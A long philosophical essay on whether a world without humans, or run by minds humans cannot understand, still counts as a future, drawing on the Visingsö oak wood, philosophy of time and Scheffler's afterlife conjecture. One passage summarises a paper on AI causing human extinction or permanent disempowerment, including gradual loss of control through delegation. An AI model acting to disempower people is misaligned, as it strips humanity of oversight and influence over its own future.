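# Whether a future without human understanding still counts as a future

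## Three meanings of "the future" and the cases in dispute

People often plant trees, endow libraries and begin research for a time they will not live to see. Philosophers and historians have asked what that time must be like for such action to make sense. The question is harder if that time has no human beings in it, or if minds that no human could understand run the world. Some people think such a world would not be a future at all, or at least not one worth working for. Others would gladly work for it if it were good.

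The oak wood on Visingsö, an island in Sweden's Lake Vättern, is a modest example of such long-range action. Sweden lost its Pomeranian territory, and the oak forests there, in the Napoleonic Wars. In the 1830s the crown began planting oaks on the island so that the navy would have timber for its ships. By the middle of the century some 300,000 oaks stood there, according to JKPG's *Visingsö’s Oak Forest*. In 1975 the head of the navy learned that the first oaks were ready, but the navy no longer built warships of oak and declined the timber. Hiking trails now run through the wood, and Jönköping Municipality recommends the island to walkers.

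The planting could serve the crown's purpose only if, some 140 years later, Sweden still existed and had a navy, someone remembered what the trees were for, and the navy wanted oak. All but the last of these conditions held. Whether the planters acted reasonably is a separate question, which depends on what they had grounds to expect in the 1830s. The wood did turn out to have a use the crown had not planned, as a place where people like to walk. An outcome can evidently give an act some worth without resembling what the agent hoped for. But the walkers are still people, and a forester of 1830 would have understood at once why they like the place. If neither were true, it would be much less clear what point the planting had.

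### Later time, historical future, practical future

The word "future" has three meanings in this story. *Later time* is whatever comes after now, whether or not anyone exists to notice it. The *historical future* is the expected continuation of a history that people see themselves as part of; for the Swedish crown, it included a kingdom with a wooden fleet. The *practical future* consists of the later states of affairs that can give a present action its point. On Visingsö, later time arrived, the historical future arrived in part, and the practical future turned out to include hikers instead of shipwrights.

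Historians use the second phrase more broadly. Simon and Tamm (2021), in *Historical Futures*, the article that opened a long collective project in the journal *History and Theory*, define historical futures as the many "transitional relations between apprehensions of the past and anticipated futures". Citing the historian Reinhart Koselleck among others, they argue that people began to expect a future unlike the past only in the eighteenth century, with the modern Western idea of history. They think a new kind of prospect has appeared since the middle of the twentieth century, which they call "disconnective" because people no longer see it as connected to the past. One example is a superintelligence that human minds could not understand. They also raise the possibility that even the "we" of the future will consist of different stuff from the "we" of the past. Such a prospect still counts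 as a historical future under their broad definition. Under the narrower definition, which requires a history that people expect to continue, the historical future ends even though time continues.

Much bad reasoning about the end of humanity starts with one of these senses and finishes with another. The most familiar example is the argument that nothing we do now matters because nothing we do now will matter in a million years. The premise is about later time, but the conclusion is about the point of acting today. Nagel (1971) replied in *The Absurd* that if the premise is true, then the state of the world in a million years does not matter today either, and that includes the fact that our acts will not matter then. He added that even if our acts were going to matter in a million years, it is hard to see how that would keep our present concerns from being absurd.

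Nagel's reply works against someone who relies on distance in time alone, but less well against someone with a particular project. In the 1830s the crown's foresters cared about a state of affairs more than a century off, and they had reason to, because their work aimed at it. A later time can matter to people even if they will not matter by then. So the reply leaves open that some later states of affairs are essential to some present acts, but it rules out deciding which ones by distance in time alone.

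A more elaborate slide appears in the work of Ray Brassier, a philosopher who defends nihilism, as Woodward (2012) reconstructs it in *The End of Time*. Brassier takes up the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard's story about the death of the sun. Some kind of thought may escape the solar system before then, but Brassier holds that none will outlast the heat death of the universe, when matter can no longer form. Since thought is certain to perish, he argues, it is already one perishable object among others, and in a sense everything is dead already.

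This is defensible up to the last step. Thought is already perishable, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it, but a fragile glass still holds water. Brassier's main target is a theory about how thought relates to reality, and his argument may succeed against that theory. A reader who concludes from it that planting oaks is pointless has also assumed that a thing has no worth while it lasts unless it lasts for ever, which Brassier's physics does not show. Woodward favours an attitude he finds in Lyotard, who treated meaning and existence as incommensurable and refused to reduce either to the other. The distinction between the practical future and later time does not require so strong a claim, since it allows facts about one to bear on the other.

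People can also confuse later time with the historical future. Simon and Tamm write that something has changed immensely since the heyday of Western modernity, "and that something is the future". In the University of Oulu's *The Future Lasts Forever*, Georg Gangl objects that this cannot be literally true. On the ordinary view of time, the past is settled and the future has yet to happen, so only the present can change. The change is in what people expect. Gangl allows that the sentence may be a deliberate play on words, and that is probably the fairer reading, since Simon and Tamm's own definition refers to anticipated futures. But he finds the same ambiguity elsewhere in their article, for instance where they describe the future as shaping the past.

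In *The Opening of Historical Futures*, the final essay of their project, Simon and Tamm (2024) reject the common complaint that contemporary societies have lost their future. They argue that the future is not closed as long as many historical futures compete. This is reasonable if "the future" means expectations, but it gives no assurance about later time, since a society could be debating a dozen futures the day before an asteroid made all of them impossible.

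A short argument can use all three senses of "the future". Someone might argue that nobody can picture a world run by machine minds as the next chapter of human history, so humanity has no future, and so there is no point in doing anything now for the sake of that world. The first claim is about the historical future. The second sounds like a claim that time is running out, and the conclusion is about the practical future. Each claim might be true, but each needs its own argument. The hopeful version is no better, because later time will come whatever happens, and that alone doesn't give anyone something to work for.

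### Five cases

The disagreement is easier to discuss using specific possible worlds, and two terms help describe them. An *heir* is any being that takes over the world after humans, whether or not it descends from them. An *opaque mind* is one whose thoughts or aims humans could not understand even if someone explained them.

| Case | Are there humans? | Is anyone conscious? | Could humans understand the minds in charge? |
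|---|---|---|---|
| No minds at all | No | No | There are none |
| Non-human heirs humans could understand | No | Yes | Yes, if any humans were there to try |
| Conscious opaque minds | No | Yes | No |
| Opaque minds without consciousness | No | No | No |
| Humans in a world run by opaque minds | Yes | Yes, the humans at least | No |

The table leaves out some combinations, such as heirs that feel nothing but whose workings a human engineer could easily follow. These heirs raise the question about consciousness, which the five cases already cover, but not the one about opacity. It may also be hard to tell which row a possible future belongs in, because from the present, conscious opaque minds and unconscious ones could look exactly alike. Lyotard warned, in Woodward's account, that we cannot say whether whatever leaves the Earth before the sun dies will truly think or feel, or will be alive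 in any sense we would recognise.

The final row is there because people confuse "no humans" with "no human understanding". Opacity depends on what humans could understand if they were there and had a patient teacher, so a future can lack humans, and therefore any actual human understanding, without being opaque. Heirs with recognisable aims, who traded, quarrelled and buried their dead, would pass that test on a planet without humans. A crowded human planet could fail it if nobody living there could be taught to understand the minds that settled its affairs.

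*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws a related distinction between human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses any meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a disempowered humanity could still survive and even prosper materially. Disempowerment can also happen gradually, as people hand over more and more decisions, although delegation does not amount to disempowerment while people keep a realistic way of taking the decisions back.

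Their distinction shows that survival settles less of the question than it may seem to. But it does not quite capture the fifth case, because people can have understanding without power, or power without understanding. A conquered people may understand its conquerors, and a patient who understands nothing about a drug may still be free to refuse it. Humans under opaque rule have lost their understanding of how the world runs, and have probably lost their influence over it too.

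Opacity is also more than ordinary ignorance. A Swedish forester of the 1830s did not know that a future navy would turn down his oaks, but he would have understood why after an hour's explanation of engines and steel hulls. Opacity is more than unpredictability too, because a person can fail to predict a move and still understand it afterwards. Unpredictability is the limit that the writer Vernor Vinge placed on human foresight about minds greater than our own.

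### Apocalypse and extinction

The historian of ideas Moynihan (2020) argues in *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* that the first case, the world without minds, differs from the apocalypse in very old stories about the end of the world. In an apocalypse, the end gives history a meaning by revealing what it was for, and value survives in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. Extinction has no such lesson and ends meaning itself, because humans vanish along with everything they find meaningful, and the physical universe continues without any aim.

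A believer in the last judgement has a very strong practical future, since every act will count at the end. Someone who expects extinction has plenty of later time but no historical future beyond a certain date. Heirs with opaque minds fit neither description well. Humanity would learn nothing from their arrival about the purpose of its history, but meaning might continue in a form that no human could read.

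Moynihan (2020), in *Existential risk and human extinction*, thinks the idea of extinction is modern because people first had to give up two assumptions that ruled out the permanent loss of any species. One was the principle of plenitude, which holds that nature never leaves a real possibility unfilled for good. The other was the belief that the cosmos is inherently moral. Plato wrote of cataclysms that swept away earlier peoples, and Lucretius of humankind perishing, but both expected the loss to be made good in time. Around 1300, theologians such as William of Ockham could conceive of a world without human minds but held that God would never make one. The new astronomy of the seventeenth century changed little at first, because people supposed that other planets held beings like themselves and that what died here would grow again elsewhere. Geology, demography and probability theory then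 weakened the old assumptions. By 1800 Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species. Population science led people to think of humanity as a single total, and in 1773 Joseph Lalande calculated the likelihood that a comet would strike the Earth. In the same decade Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth perished, our species would disappear with it irreversibly.

According to Salon (2023), the Greek thinker Xenophanes believed that the Earth alternates between wet and dry phases and that each wet phase kills every human being. This is the extinction of a species, but not the permanent extinction on which Moynihan's claim depends, because in Xenophanes' scheme humans always return and have done so infinitely often. Moynihan's claim is safest in the narrow form that the ancients could think of a time without humans, but not of a time after which there would never be any again.

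*Elites Against Extinction*, a review in the Los Angeles Review of Books, raises a different objection to this story. It complains that Moynihan's book *X-Risk* presents the discovery of extinction as a triumph of Enlightenment reason and never uses the word "eugenics" in its 424 pages. This is a serious charge against the book as a history of who worried about human survival, and why. But the contrast between the two ideas does not depend on the motives of the people who drew it, so it can be valid even if the triumphal story is wrong.

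The idea that something might succeed humanity is nearly as old as the modern idea of extinction. In the 1750s the naturalist Georges Buffon wondered which animals would inherit the Earth after us. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), which Moynihan regards as the first proper depiction of human extinction, a pandemic destroys humanity and the rest of nature lives on. Animals have minds of a sort, so the world Shelley describes is not strictly mindless. Whether their survival makes it any less of an ending depends on what one thinks a future needs.

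### Seven conditions

People who deny that one of the five worlds could give present action a point usually believe that it lacks something essential. The candidates come to seven, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest:

1. There has to be a later time at all, even if no mind exists then to think of it.
2. Present projects have to depend on that later time for their point, as the philosopher Samuel Scheffler supposes when he conjectures that people would lose confidence in the value of many activities if they knew that humanity was about to end.
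3. The heirs have to be human.
4. Someone has to experience what happens.
5. What happens has to continue the history that people now see themselves as part of.
6. Humans have to be capable of understanding it.
7. People acting now have to be able to tell which of their acts would make it better.

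## Whether there is a future when no mind exists

Astronomers have good grounds for saying that the Sun will swell and scorch the Earth in some billions of years. In about five billion years, the Sun will run short of the hydrogen it fuses into helium and expand into a red giant, before contracting into a white dwarf. It will lose mass as it expands, which should let the Earth move to a wider orbit, but Woodward cites calculations by the astronomers Schröder and Smith in which the Sun engulfs the Earth anyway. Schröder and Smith mention a proposal to save the Earth by making an asteroid pass close by and tug it outwards, so the forecast is more certain if nobody is left to try this.

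Suppose that no humans, heirs or animals are left. Most people would say that the sentence is still true, because the Sun's fuel will run out whether or not anyone watches. Several philosophers have doubted this, or have accepted the sentence only after changing what it means. If they are right, the world without minds fails the most basic of the seven conditions, because it contains no later time.

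### Past and future, earlier and later

McTaggart (1908), in *The Unreality of Time*, distinguished two ways people place events in time. In what he called the A series, every event is past, present or future. In the B series, every event is earlier than some events and later than others. Relations in the B series never change. If the Earth's formation is ever earlier than its scorching, it is always earlier. An event's position in the A series changes constantly: the scorching is now in the far future, will be slightly nearer tomorrow, and on ordinary assumptions will one day be present and then past.

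The sentence about the Sun uses both the A series and the B series. The word "will" puts the swelling in the future, which is a position in the A series. The phrase "in some billions of years" puts it that long after the moment of speaking, which is a relation in the B series. A mind might be necessary for one series but not the other.

In a 1967 lecture, printed as *The Meaning of Time*, the philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum argued that "now" depends on minds but that the B series, the ordering of events as earlier or later, does not. He held that a physical event happens now only if a being with a mind experiences it at that time and is aware of doing so. For a gunshot to happen now, someone has to hear it and judge, while hearing it, that he is hearing it. Grünbaum allowed that the mind could belong to an extraterrestrial, or perhaps to a sufficiently complex computer. But sensation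 without judgement is not enough, so if the animals that outlive humanity in Shelley's *The Last Man* only feel, nothing in their world happens now.

On Grünbaum's view, the sentence about the Sun is true simply because the swelling happens billions of years after anyone utters the sentence. Oddly, if no mind exists at that time, the swelling will never be present, or "now", even though it happens after some events and before others.

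The main reason for believing this comes from physics. Physicists describe how a star changes from one time to another without using the idea of a present moment. This settles little by itself, because someone who believes in an objective present can answer that physicists leave it out. Baker (1975), in *Temporal Becoming*, admits that the dispute, put that way, ends in stalemate, and tries to turn the appeal to physics into an argument that opponents would have to answer. A related worry is that physicists rely on "now" without saying so when they choose a zero point for their dates. Grünbaum replied that they could count from the big bang, picking it out as the one state with nothing before it, and that a different zero point would only renumber the same events. Earlier and later can also be told apart without a flowing present. Grünbaum (1973), in *Is there a "flow" of time or temporal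 "becoming"?*, held that irreversible processes distinguish them by giving the two directions of time different structures. For example, a star turns hydrogen into helium but does not turn it back.

McTaggart argued that there is no time without change, and that nothing changes in the B series, which orders events as earlier or later, because an event can neither lose its place nor turn into another event. The death of Queen Anne always has the same causes and effects and is always the death of an English queen. It changes only in that it was once future, then became present, and now recedes into the past. So without an A series, which orders events as past, present or future, there is no change and no time, and therefore no earlier or later. McTaggart then argued that the A series cannot be real, because any account of past and future has to use "has been" and "will be" and is therefore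 circular. He concluded that time is unreal.

Grünbaum thought that past, present and future exist only for minds. McTaggart thought that earlier and later exist only where past, present and future do. Together, these premises imply that the Sun cannot swell after the last mind has gone, because there would be no "after". Neither philosopher accepted both premises. Grünbaum thought that events could be earlier or later than one another (the B series) without being past, present or future (the A series). McTaggart thought that nothing is really past, present or future, with or without minds, so on his view a future without minds is no less real than any other time.

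McTaggart's premise is probably the weaker of the two. An astronomer who says that the Sun will change means that it has one radius at one time and a much larger radius at a later time. McTaggart would answer that both facts are permanent. They are, but the Sun still differs between the two times, and it is hard to see what more change would require.

Grünbaum's premise also has critics. Craig (2000), in *Three Arguments for the Mind-Dependence of Becoming*, points out that the account of "now" is circular, because the hearer of the gunshot has to judge that he is hearing it *now*. Grünbaum admitted the circularity but thought it harmless, because he was trying to show that "now" depends on minds, not to define it away. McGilvray (1979), in *A Defense of Physical Becoming*, argues that the account cannot plausibly explain how speakers coordinate in time when they talk to each other.

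The most useful objection seems to come from Fitzgerald (1974), who argues in *Nowness and the Understanding of Time* that Grünbaum conflates the property people express by the word "now" with the feeling of duration. Fitzgerald distinguishes both from the elapsing that many people attribute to physical processes themselves. Arguments about the word "now" cannot show that this elapsing depends on minds. So even if no one can call the Sun's swelling "present", it may still take time in as full a sense as an afternoon that someone experiences.

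The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Being and Becoming in Modern Physics* (2001) describes such questions as more than two thousand years old, with no resolution in sight. The sentence about the Sun holds on either view. If Grünbaum is right, it is true because of the B series. If his critics are right and the present is a feature of the physical world, the Sun's swelling will one day be present, whether or not anyone is there to observe it.

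### Time for someone

Freundlich raises a deeper doubt, which extends to the B series, in *"Becoming" and the Asymmetries of Time*. The argument starts from the view that claims about the world must rest on experience, and concludes that physical time has a meaning only through experienced time. Experience may be how people come to understand the word "later", but the word could still apply to events nobody experiences, just as "heavy", which children learn by lifting things, applies to a boulder nobody has ever lifted.

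Phenomenologists, who study things as they appear in experience, have a stronger case, because they do not treat time as something that could exist first and then appear to someone. In *Being and Time* (1927) Martin Heidegger described past, present and future as three ways human existence reaches beyond itself. A person is always coming from something and heading for something. According to Joan Stambaugh's introduction to Heidegger's *On Time and Being* (1977), the unity of these three constitutes "the mysterious transparency and openness which characterize human awareness". In his late lecture *Time and Being*, Heidegger wrote that when people accept the presence of things, "four-dimensional true time has reached us". The fourth dimension is the interplay that holds past, present and future together. He also wrote of "bringing man into his own as the being who perceives Being", and said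 that man perceives Being by standing within true time.

If time in this sense depends on human beings, the sentence about the Sun is hard to defend. Heidegger sometimes accepted this consequence. In lectures of 1935 he said that, strictly speaking, one cannot say there was a time when there were no human beings.

Heidegger's interpreters disagree about what such remarks commit him to. Stambaugh thinks that by the end of *Being and Time* he was already giving up the question of what makes things possible, which counts against reading him as saying that time requires humans. Thomas Sheehan goes further in *What does Heidegger mean by "time"?*, noting that Heidegger later paraphrased "time and being" as "clearing and meaningful presence". A clearing here is the open space in which things can make sense to someone. On Sheehan's reading, "no time without humans" would mean that without humans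 nothing makes sense to anybody, though physical events such as the swelling of the Sun could still happen.

Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that things by themselves have no past or future. His starting example was a person in the middle of an ordinary working day, who has the morning behind him and the evening ahead without having to remember the one or picture the other. Merleau-Ponty called this a field of presence, with the past and future as its two edges, and such a field needs someone in the middle of it. Tomorrow's river water is already somewhere upstream, and it is "still to come" only for a person on the bank. The Sun fits this description too, since the hydrogen it will burn in its last years is already there, and only someone who looks ahead can treat its burning as future.

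Merleau-Ponty wrote that the cloud of gas from which the solar system formed lies in front of us, in the world of human culture, and not behind us at our origin. Some readers take this to mean that subjects partly constitute the world that scientists study, and so cannot be a mere part of it. Others emphasise the body and its surroundings, and a note to Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* supports them: "Each consciousness is born in the world". His translator, Donald Landes, reads him as criticising the belief in "a fully determinate universe in itself", not the everyday belief in things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maurice Merleau-Ponty* likewise presents him as looking for an alternative to both idealism and realism.

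Merleau-Ponty and Grünbaum both tie past and future to someone's point of view, but they differ over what is left without one. Grünbaum thought an ordered series of events would remain, and that it was reasonable to call that series time.

Science and everyday experience can give different accounts of a sunset without competing. Pierre Hadot, a historian of philosophy whom Woodward quotes, argues that even for the astronomer who goes home at night "the sun rises and sets, and the earth is immobile". On this view, Copernicus changed what the learned say but not what people perceive in everyday life. But the Sun's swelling and the Earth's formation have no everyday account, because no one experiences them. A scientific statement about these events is either true as it stands or needs a new interpretation.

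### The argument from the time before life

On this point, the French philosopher Quentin Meillassoux argues against everyone who holds that we only ever have access to the relation between thinking and being, and never to either apart from the other. He calls this view correlationism and finds it in most philosophy since Kant, including phenomenology. Woodward presents his argument in five steps.

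1. Scientists can date events from before there was life on Earth. They use materials that exist today, such as an isotope with a known rate of decay. From the amount that has decayed, they calculate how long the process has been going on.
2. Among their results is the statement that the Earth formed 4.56 billion years ago. No thought existed then to which the event could have appeared.
3. A correlationist cannot leave this statement as it is. She has to add "for us": the Earth formed 4.56 billion years ago *for us*, meaning that anyone who checks the evidence today will have to agree on that date.
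4. Meillassoux then asks whether the Earth did form at that time, yes or no. He expects her to say both. Yes, because everyone can verify the claim. No, because the event cannot really have taken place as described, if the description makes sense only within a relation to thought that did not yet exist.
5. If the statement had no merit except that people now agree on it, the scientists who took the trouble to test it would have no interest in it. They want to know what happened. Meillassoux concludes that there is "no possible compromise between the correlation and the arche-fossil", which is his name for the dated material.

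The correlationist's best answer is to reject the "no" in step 4. She can accept exactly the order of events that geologists report, in which the Earth came first, then life, and minds much later. Her claim is about the conditions under which anyone can state or understand that order. She can say that these conditions are not events, so it is a mistake to ask whether they came before or after the Earth. Similarly, rocks had a length before anyone invented the metre, even though no one can give that length in metres without the convention.

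This is a respectable answer, but the comparison with the metre weakens it. If the rock already had its length, then something about it did not depend on the convention, and a correlationist who accepts the same about the Earth has accepted most of what Meillassoux wants. It is also doubtful that conditions of understanding can be entirely outside time, because they exist only where someone understands something, and those who understand have bodies and were born at particular times. Merleau-Ponty acknowledges this difficulty in the note about consciousness being born in the world, where he admits that we still have to understand how consciousness can appear to itself as part of nature.

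So the words "for us" either make no difference to whether the Earth formed, or make a difference that no geologist could accept. The same holds for whether the Sun will swell. A correlationist may paraphrase "the Sun will swell" as "all present evidence obliges us to expect that the Sun will swell". But this paraphrase is about evidence, and it could be true even if the Sun never swelled. The original sentence would then be false, so the two do not mean the same thing.

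### Brassier's turn to extinction

Brassier agrees with Meillassoux's conclusion but finds the argument too weak. He thinks a correlationist can always treat the world before thought as something that present-day thinkers project into the past. He therefore looks for a time that no one can treat this way, and believes he has found it after the end of thought. He quotes Lyotard's story of the Sun's death, after which "there will be no thought left to know its death took place".

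Brassier uses "extinction" to mean more than the death of a species. Correlationists give thought a special status because everything else appears in relation to it. Brassier argues against that status on the grounds that thought is certain to end, a certainty that also led him to say that everything is dead already.

It is unclear whether turning to the future strengthens the argument. Brassier holds that extinction, unlike the time before life, does not fit into ordinary chronology. Yet astronomers place the Sun's formation and its future swelling on the same timescale, at roughly equal distances from the present. A correlationist who can project backwards from today can presumably project forwards too. No one will be left to look back after extinction, but this matters only if an event needs a *later* thinker to give it sense, and a correlationist has no reason to require that when an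 earlier one will do. Meillassoux's existing objection to correlationism, that the added "for us" either adds nothing or is false, is better, and it applies equally to the time before life and the time after extinction.

Brassier's conclusion about meaning goes well beyond either argument. He borrows from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars a contrast between two pictures of human beings, one as persons with beliefs, desires and purposes, the other as complex physical systems. Sellars thought both were essential, but Brassier wants the second to destroy the first, and with it the idea that human activity has a meaning. He writes that reality is "indifferent to our existence", and he thinks philosophers should stop trying to make people feel at home in it. He sees nihilism as a "speculative opportunity" rather than an "existential quandary".

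But foresters plant oaks without supposing that the Sun cares about them. A reality that exists without minds would make life meaningless only if nothing could matter to people unless it also mattered to the universe, and reality's indifference alone does not show that. He also still finds value in understanding, since he calls disenchantment an achievement of intellectual maturity and thinks better understanding is worth the loss of familiar meanings. In *Physics and Nihilism*, Pauri argues more generally that people who draw nihilism from physics, such as the physicist Weinberg, misunderstand the nature and scope of physical description.

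### Whether we will have lived

So far the question has been whether a sentence spoken now can be true of a time without minds. The reverse question is whether it will be true, once the Sun has burnt the Earth, that people lived here. Some writers have thought that a statement in the future perfect, such as "we will have lived", can be true only if someone survives.

Günther Anders, a German philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons from the 1950s onwards, feared that a nuclear war would destroy the past along with the future. The dead live on, in a way, as long as others remember them. With no one left to remember, he thought, it would be as though nothing had ever existed.

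Robert Spaemann, a German Catholic philosopher, used the future perfect tense to argue for the existence of God. He held that whatever is real now will always have been real. If it could one day be false that we lived, he argued, then we would not really be living now. But he also thought that a past fact needs some consciousness to preserve it. Since human memories and traces will eventually disappear, he concluded that there must be a consciousness that never loses anything.

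Anders and Spaemann both assume that to have been is to be remembered by someone. Anders accepts that the past is therefore lost when no one is left to remember it, while Spaemann holds that it cannot be lost and so needs God to remember it. It is simpler to reject the assumption. McTaggart wrote that even at the last moment of time, if there is one, the death of Queen Anne "will still be a death of an English Queen". He thought that an event can never drop out of a series it has once belonged to, and he did not say that this depends on anyone keeping a record of it.

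There is a good reason to side with McTaggart here. If a past event depended on someone remembering it, a murderer who killed every witness and then died without confessing would have made it true that no murder happened. Hardly anyone believes this, and Spaemann did not. He could reply that God remembers the crime. But people who do not believe in God are just as sure that the victim died, so their certainty cannot depend on God's memory.

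It is harder to say what makes such statements true, and the answer depends on one's view of time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses dinosaurs to illustrate three views. On the growing-past theory, the past and present are real but the future is not, so dinosaurs are real. Eternalists make no objective distinction between past, present and future things, so for them dinosaurs are as real as we are. On either view, our lives themselves make it true that we lived. Presentists think that only the present is real and that dinosaurs no longer are, so they need something else to make statements about the past true. They can say it is simply a fact about the present that there used to be dinosaurs. Or they can appeal to the traces that remain, but then statements about a past with no remaining traces may not be true. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz accepted this consequence and even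 found it comforting, because it meant that once all the effects of a moment of suffering or guilt were gone, it might no longer be true that the moment had happened.

On Łukasiewicz's view, it would matter a great deal how thoroughly the Sun burns the Earth. But a surviving trace would be enough to preserve a fact, even with no one to observe it. A space probe drifting among the stars, for example, would preserve the fact that someone built it. So this view does not support Anders either.

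Anders may have been expressing a kind of grief more than a doctrine about truth. Nobody would mourn the dead or continue what they began, and for everyone who might have cared, it would be as if the dead had never lived. That would be a real loss to people and their purposes, but it would still be true that the dead had lived.

### What a later time cannot decide

Each of the five worlds has a later time. This is as true of the world without minds as of a crowded one, because the Sun swells after today in both. A reader can reach this conclusion through Grünbaum's B series or through a physical present that moves on without us. A cautious correlationist can also say that the Sun will swell after today, adding an interpretation that doesn't change the forecast. Those who think time is unreal must reject the conclusion, but they have no more reason to worry about the far future than about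 this evening. Those who hold, with Heidegger in his boldest moments, that there is strictly no time without human beings must reject it too, and they would also have to say that there was no time when the Earth formed.

Later time alone still gives nobody anything to work for. The Sun will swell whether people prevent a nuclear war or start one, so its swelling cannot make one action better than the other. We will also have lived whatever we do, but *how* we will have lived depends on us, and the end of the Earth cannot undo it. This gives some comfort to a person whose act was good in itself, such as a kindness to a dying friend, but less to a person whose act was a step towards something else.

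Foresters on Visingsö planted oaks to supply the crown's navy with timber. Suppose a comet had killed every person in 1900 but spared the trees. The year 1975 would still have come, and the oaks would have been ready on time. It would still have been true that the crown had planted them for its ships, but there would have been no navy to take the timber and nobody to walk in the wood.

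## How people who live later give present projects their point

In the comet story, the foresters of Visingsö fail because nobody is left to use their wood. The American writer Jonathan Schell thought the end of humanity would take away much more than the success of particular plans. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), a book about nuclear war, he distinguished the untimely death of everyone alive from the cancellation of all future generations, which he called a second death and thought "in a sense even huger". To separate the two losses, he imagined a substance that sterilised everybody but did no other harm, so that humanity would die out without anyone dying early.

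The sterilised would lose something too, because in Schell's view people act in a world they share with the dead and the unborn. He suggested that to live a fully human life, people must feel connected to the generations before and after them. According to Philosophy Now's *Absolute Vulnerability*, what Schell calls the second death includes the loss of humanity's whole cultural memory. A law, a marriage or a song gets its meaning partly from what earlier people did and what later people may make of it, and extinction would leave no one to make anything of it.

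The political thinker Hans Morgenthau made a similar point in a 1961 editorial, which *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler, 2020) discusses alongside more recent work. Popular magazines at the time showed Americans climbing out of their bunkers a few days after a nuclear attack to rebuild. Morgenthau replied that people try to live on after death by leaving works to others, as members of an "unbroken chain" from the past into the future. He argued that a nuclear war that broke this chain would make even heroism pointless, because no historian would be left to record it.

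Schell and Morgenthau describe the loss on the scale of a whole world, which makes it hard to assess. A reader can agree that human life goes on in a shared world and still doubt that the value of relieving a toothache depends on people born in 2200. Literary Hub's *The Repugnance of Human Extinction* quotes Schell as part of a search for a reason "closer to home" than the lost wellbeing of people who will never exist. The best-known attempt to find one starts with a single person's remaining years.

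### An asteroid and a world without births

In *The Afterlife*, two lectures given at Berkeley, Scheffler (2012) asks each listener to suppose that she will live a normal lifespan but a giant asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. He calls the survival of other people after one's own death the "collective afterlife", and he speaks mainly to those who, like him, expect no other afterlife.

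He thinks few people would dismiss the news on the grounds that they would be dead before the asteroid hit. If that is right, people care about events they will never experience. He also thinks few would first weigh the end of love and friendship against the end of torture and misery to decide whether the asteroid was bad news overall. He infers from this that people want the things they value to last, rather than simply wanting the best total outcome.

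Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, doubts that the reactions reveal so much. Someone who thinks that only experiences have value can also be dismayed, out of sympathy for the last generation, who will grieve and watch their plans fail. Our first reaction may also differ from our considered one. If we could keep humanity going only by creating people whose lives were barely worth living, we would surely weigh their misery before deciding. Cholbi does not deny that people have reason to hope others will survive them, but he argues that this hope fits several theories of value equally well. This seems right, and it does not weaken the claim that present projects depend on later people, since that claim then needs no contested theory to support it.

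The asteroid case holds the length of one's own life fixed, so dismay at it cannot be fear of dying early. It could still be fear for others, since any children and friends who outlive the listener by a month will die violently, and horror at this could overwhelm every other response. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), set in 2021, in which no one has given birth for more than twenty-five years. Everybody can live out a normal life, and there are no victims, because the people who would have been born never exist. Any distress that remains must be about something other than the early death of people one loves. Schell had isolated the same loss ten years before the novel, with his example of a sterilising substance.

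Two other explanations of the distress still apply in the infertility case. One is that the youngest people will grow old with nobody to nurse or feed them, so they and those who rely on them have selfish reasons to despair. Scheffler answers by imagining robots that guarantee everyone a comfortable old age. He finds it incredible that people would then face the end of humanity as calmly as they now face their own deaths. The other explanation is disappointed expectation, since people in the novel grew up believing that humanity would go on. Scheffler thinks that a generation raised knowing it was the last would lack confidence in its activities from the start. Both answers are only judgements about what seems likely, but they are reasonable.

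James's novel is weak support for this idea. Hiller (2023) points out in *Valuing the "Afterlife"* that its characters hoard goods because they will have no younger people to look after them, and that this helps to break their society. Alfonso Cuarón's film version ends with the birth of a child, but the factions go on fighting. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, sensibly asks readers to suppose that the economy holds up and that people still treat one another decently. Otherwise readers could agree that life in such a world would be bad without learning how much the absence of later generations contributed to that.

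Scheffler's afterlife conjecture is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many, though not all, sorts of activity, no longer see reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. He admits that such predictions about human behaviour are of doubtful reliability and that nobody can verify them, and he asks his audience to assume this one is true for the sake of what follows.

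He offers no experiment or survey to support the conjecture. Hiller thinks that how much people value future generations is a question for social science, and refers to two bodies of research with differing findings. Economists find that people heavily discount benefits to later generations. Psychologists following Erik Erikson find that people often develop a concern for those who come after them, especially later in life, which they call generativity. As Hiller describes them, neither group asks what people would still think worth doing if no one else were going to be born. The conjecture remains an informed guess, and a safer one for some activities than for others.

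### What each kind of project needs from later people

Cancer research is Scheffler's main example, and it depends on later people in two ways. A cure may be decades off, so the work may need successors to finish it. And most of a cure's value comes from the suffering it would prevent over a long period, so even a cure found tomorrow would be worth far less if humanity had only a few years left. Improving earthquake protection, planting oaks and many political reforms depend on later people in the same ways.

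It may seem trivial that people give up goals they cannot reach. Scheffler agrees that it is, and says the interesting fact is a different one. Researchers work cheerfully towards cures they do not expect to live to see. Their own deaths do not make the work pointless, but the absence of anyone after them would. (This assumes that people can tell which present acts will help later ones, which is a separate difficulty.)

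Not every long-term goal depends on later people. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, Altshuler considers someone trying to save the African rhino from human beings, a project that requires rhinos to survive but not people. An asteroid that destroyed the Earth would make her efforts useless. Human infertility might make them more urgent, because she would only have to protect the animals until the last human was gone.

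Traditions also need successors because, as Scheffler describes them, their purpose is to preserve what people value beyond the life of any one person or generation. Altshuler's examples include Cajun cooking, stamp collecting and rabbinical study. Someone may start brewing beer for fun, but it is hard to imagine her becoming passionate about the craft without caring whether anyone brews after her. Scheffler adds that taking part in a tradition, or belonging to a people, gives a person a place in the world after her death, so that world seems "more like a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers.

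A tradition can stop giving comfort and still have a point. A brewer who learns that she is the last may lose all the comfort of her tradition and still make good beer for her neighbours, but she can no longer pass the craft on. How much this spoils her activity depends on how much of it was teaching and preserving the craft rather than brewing.

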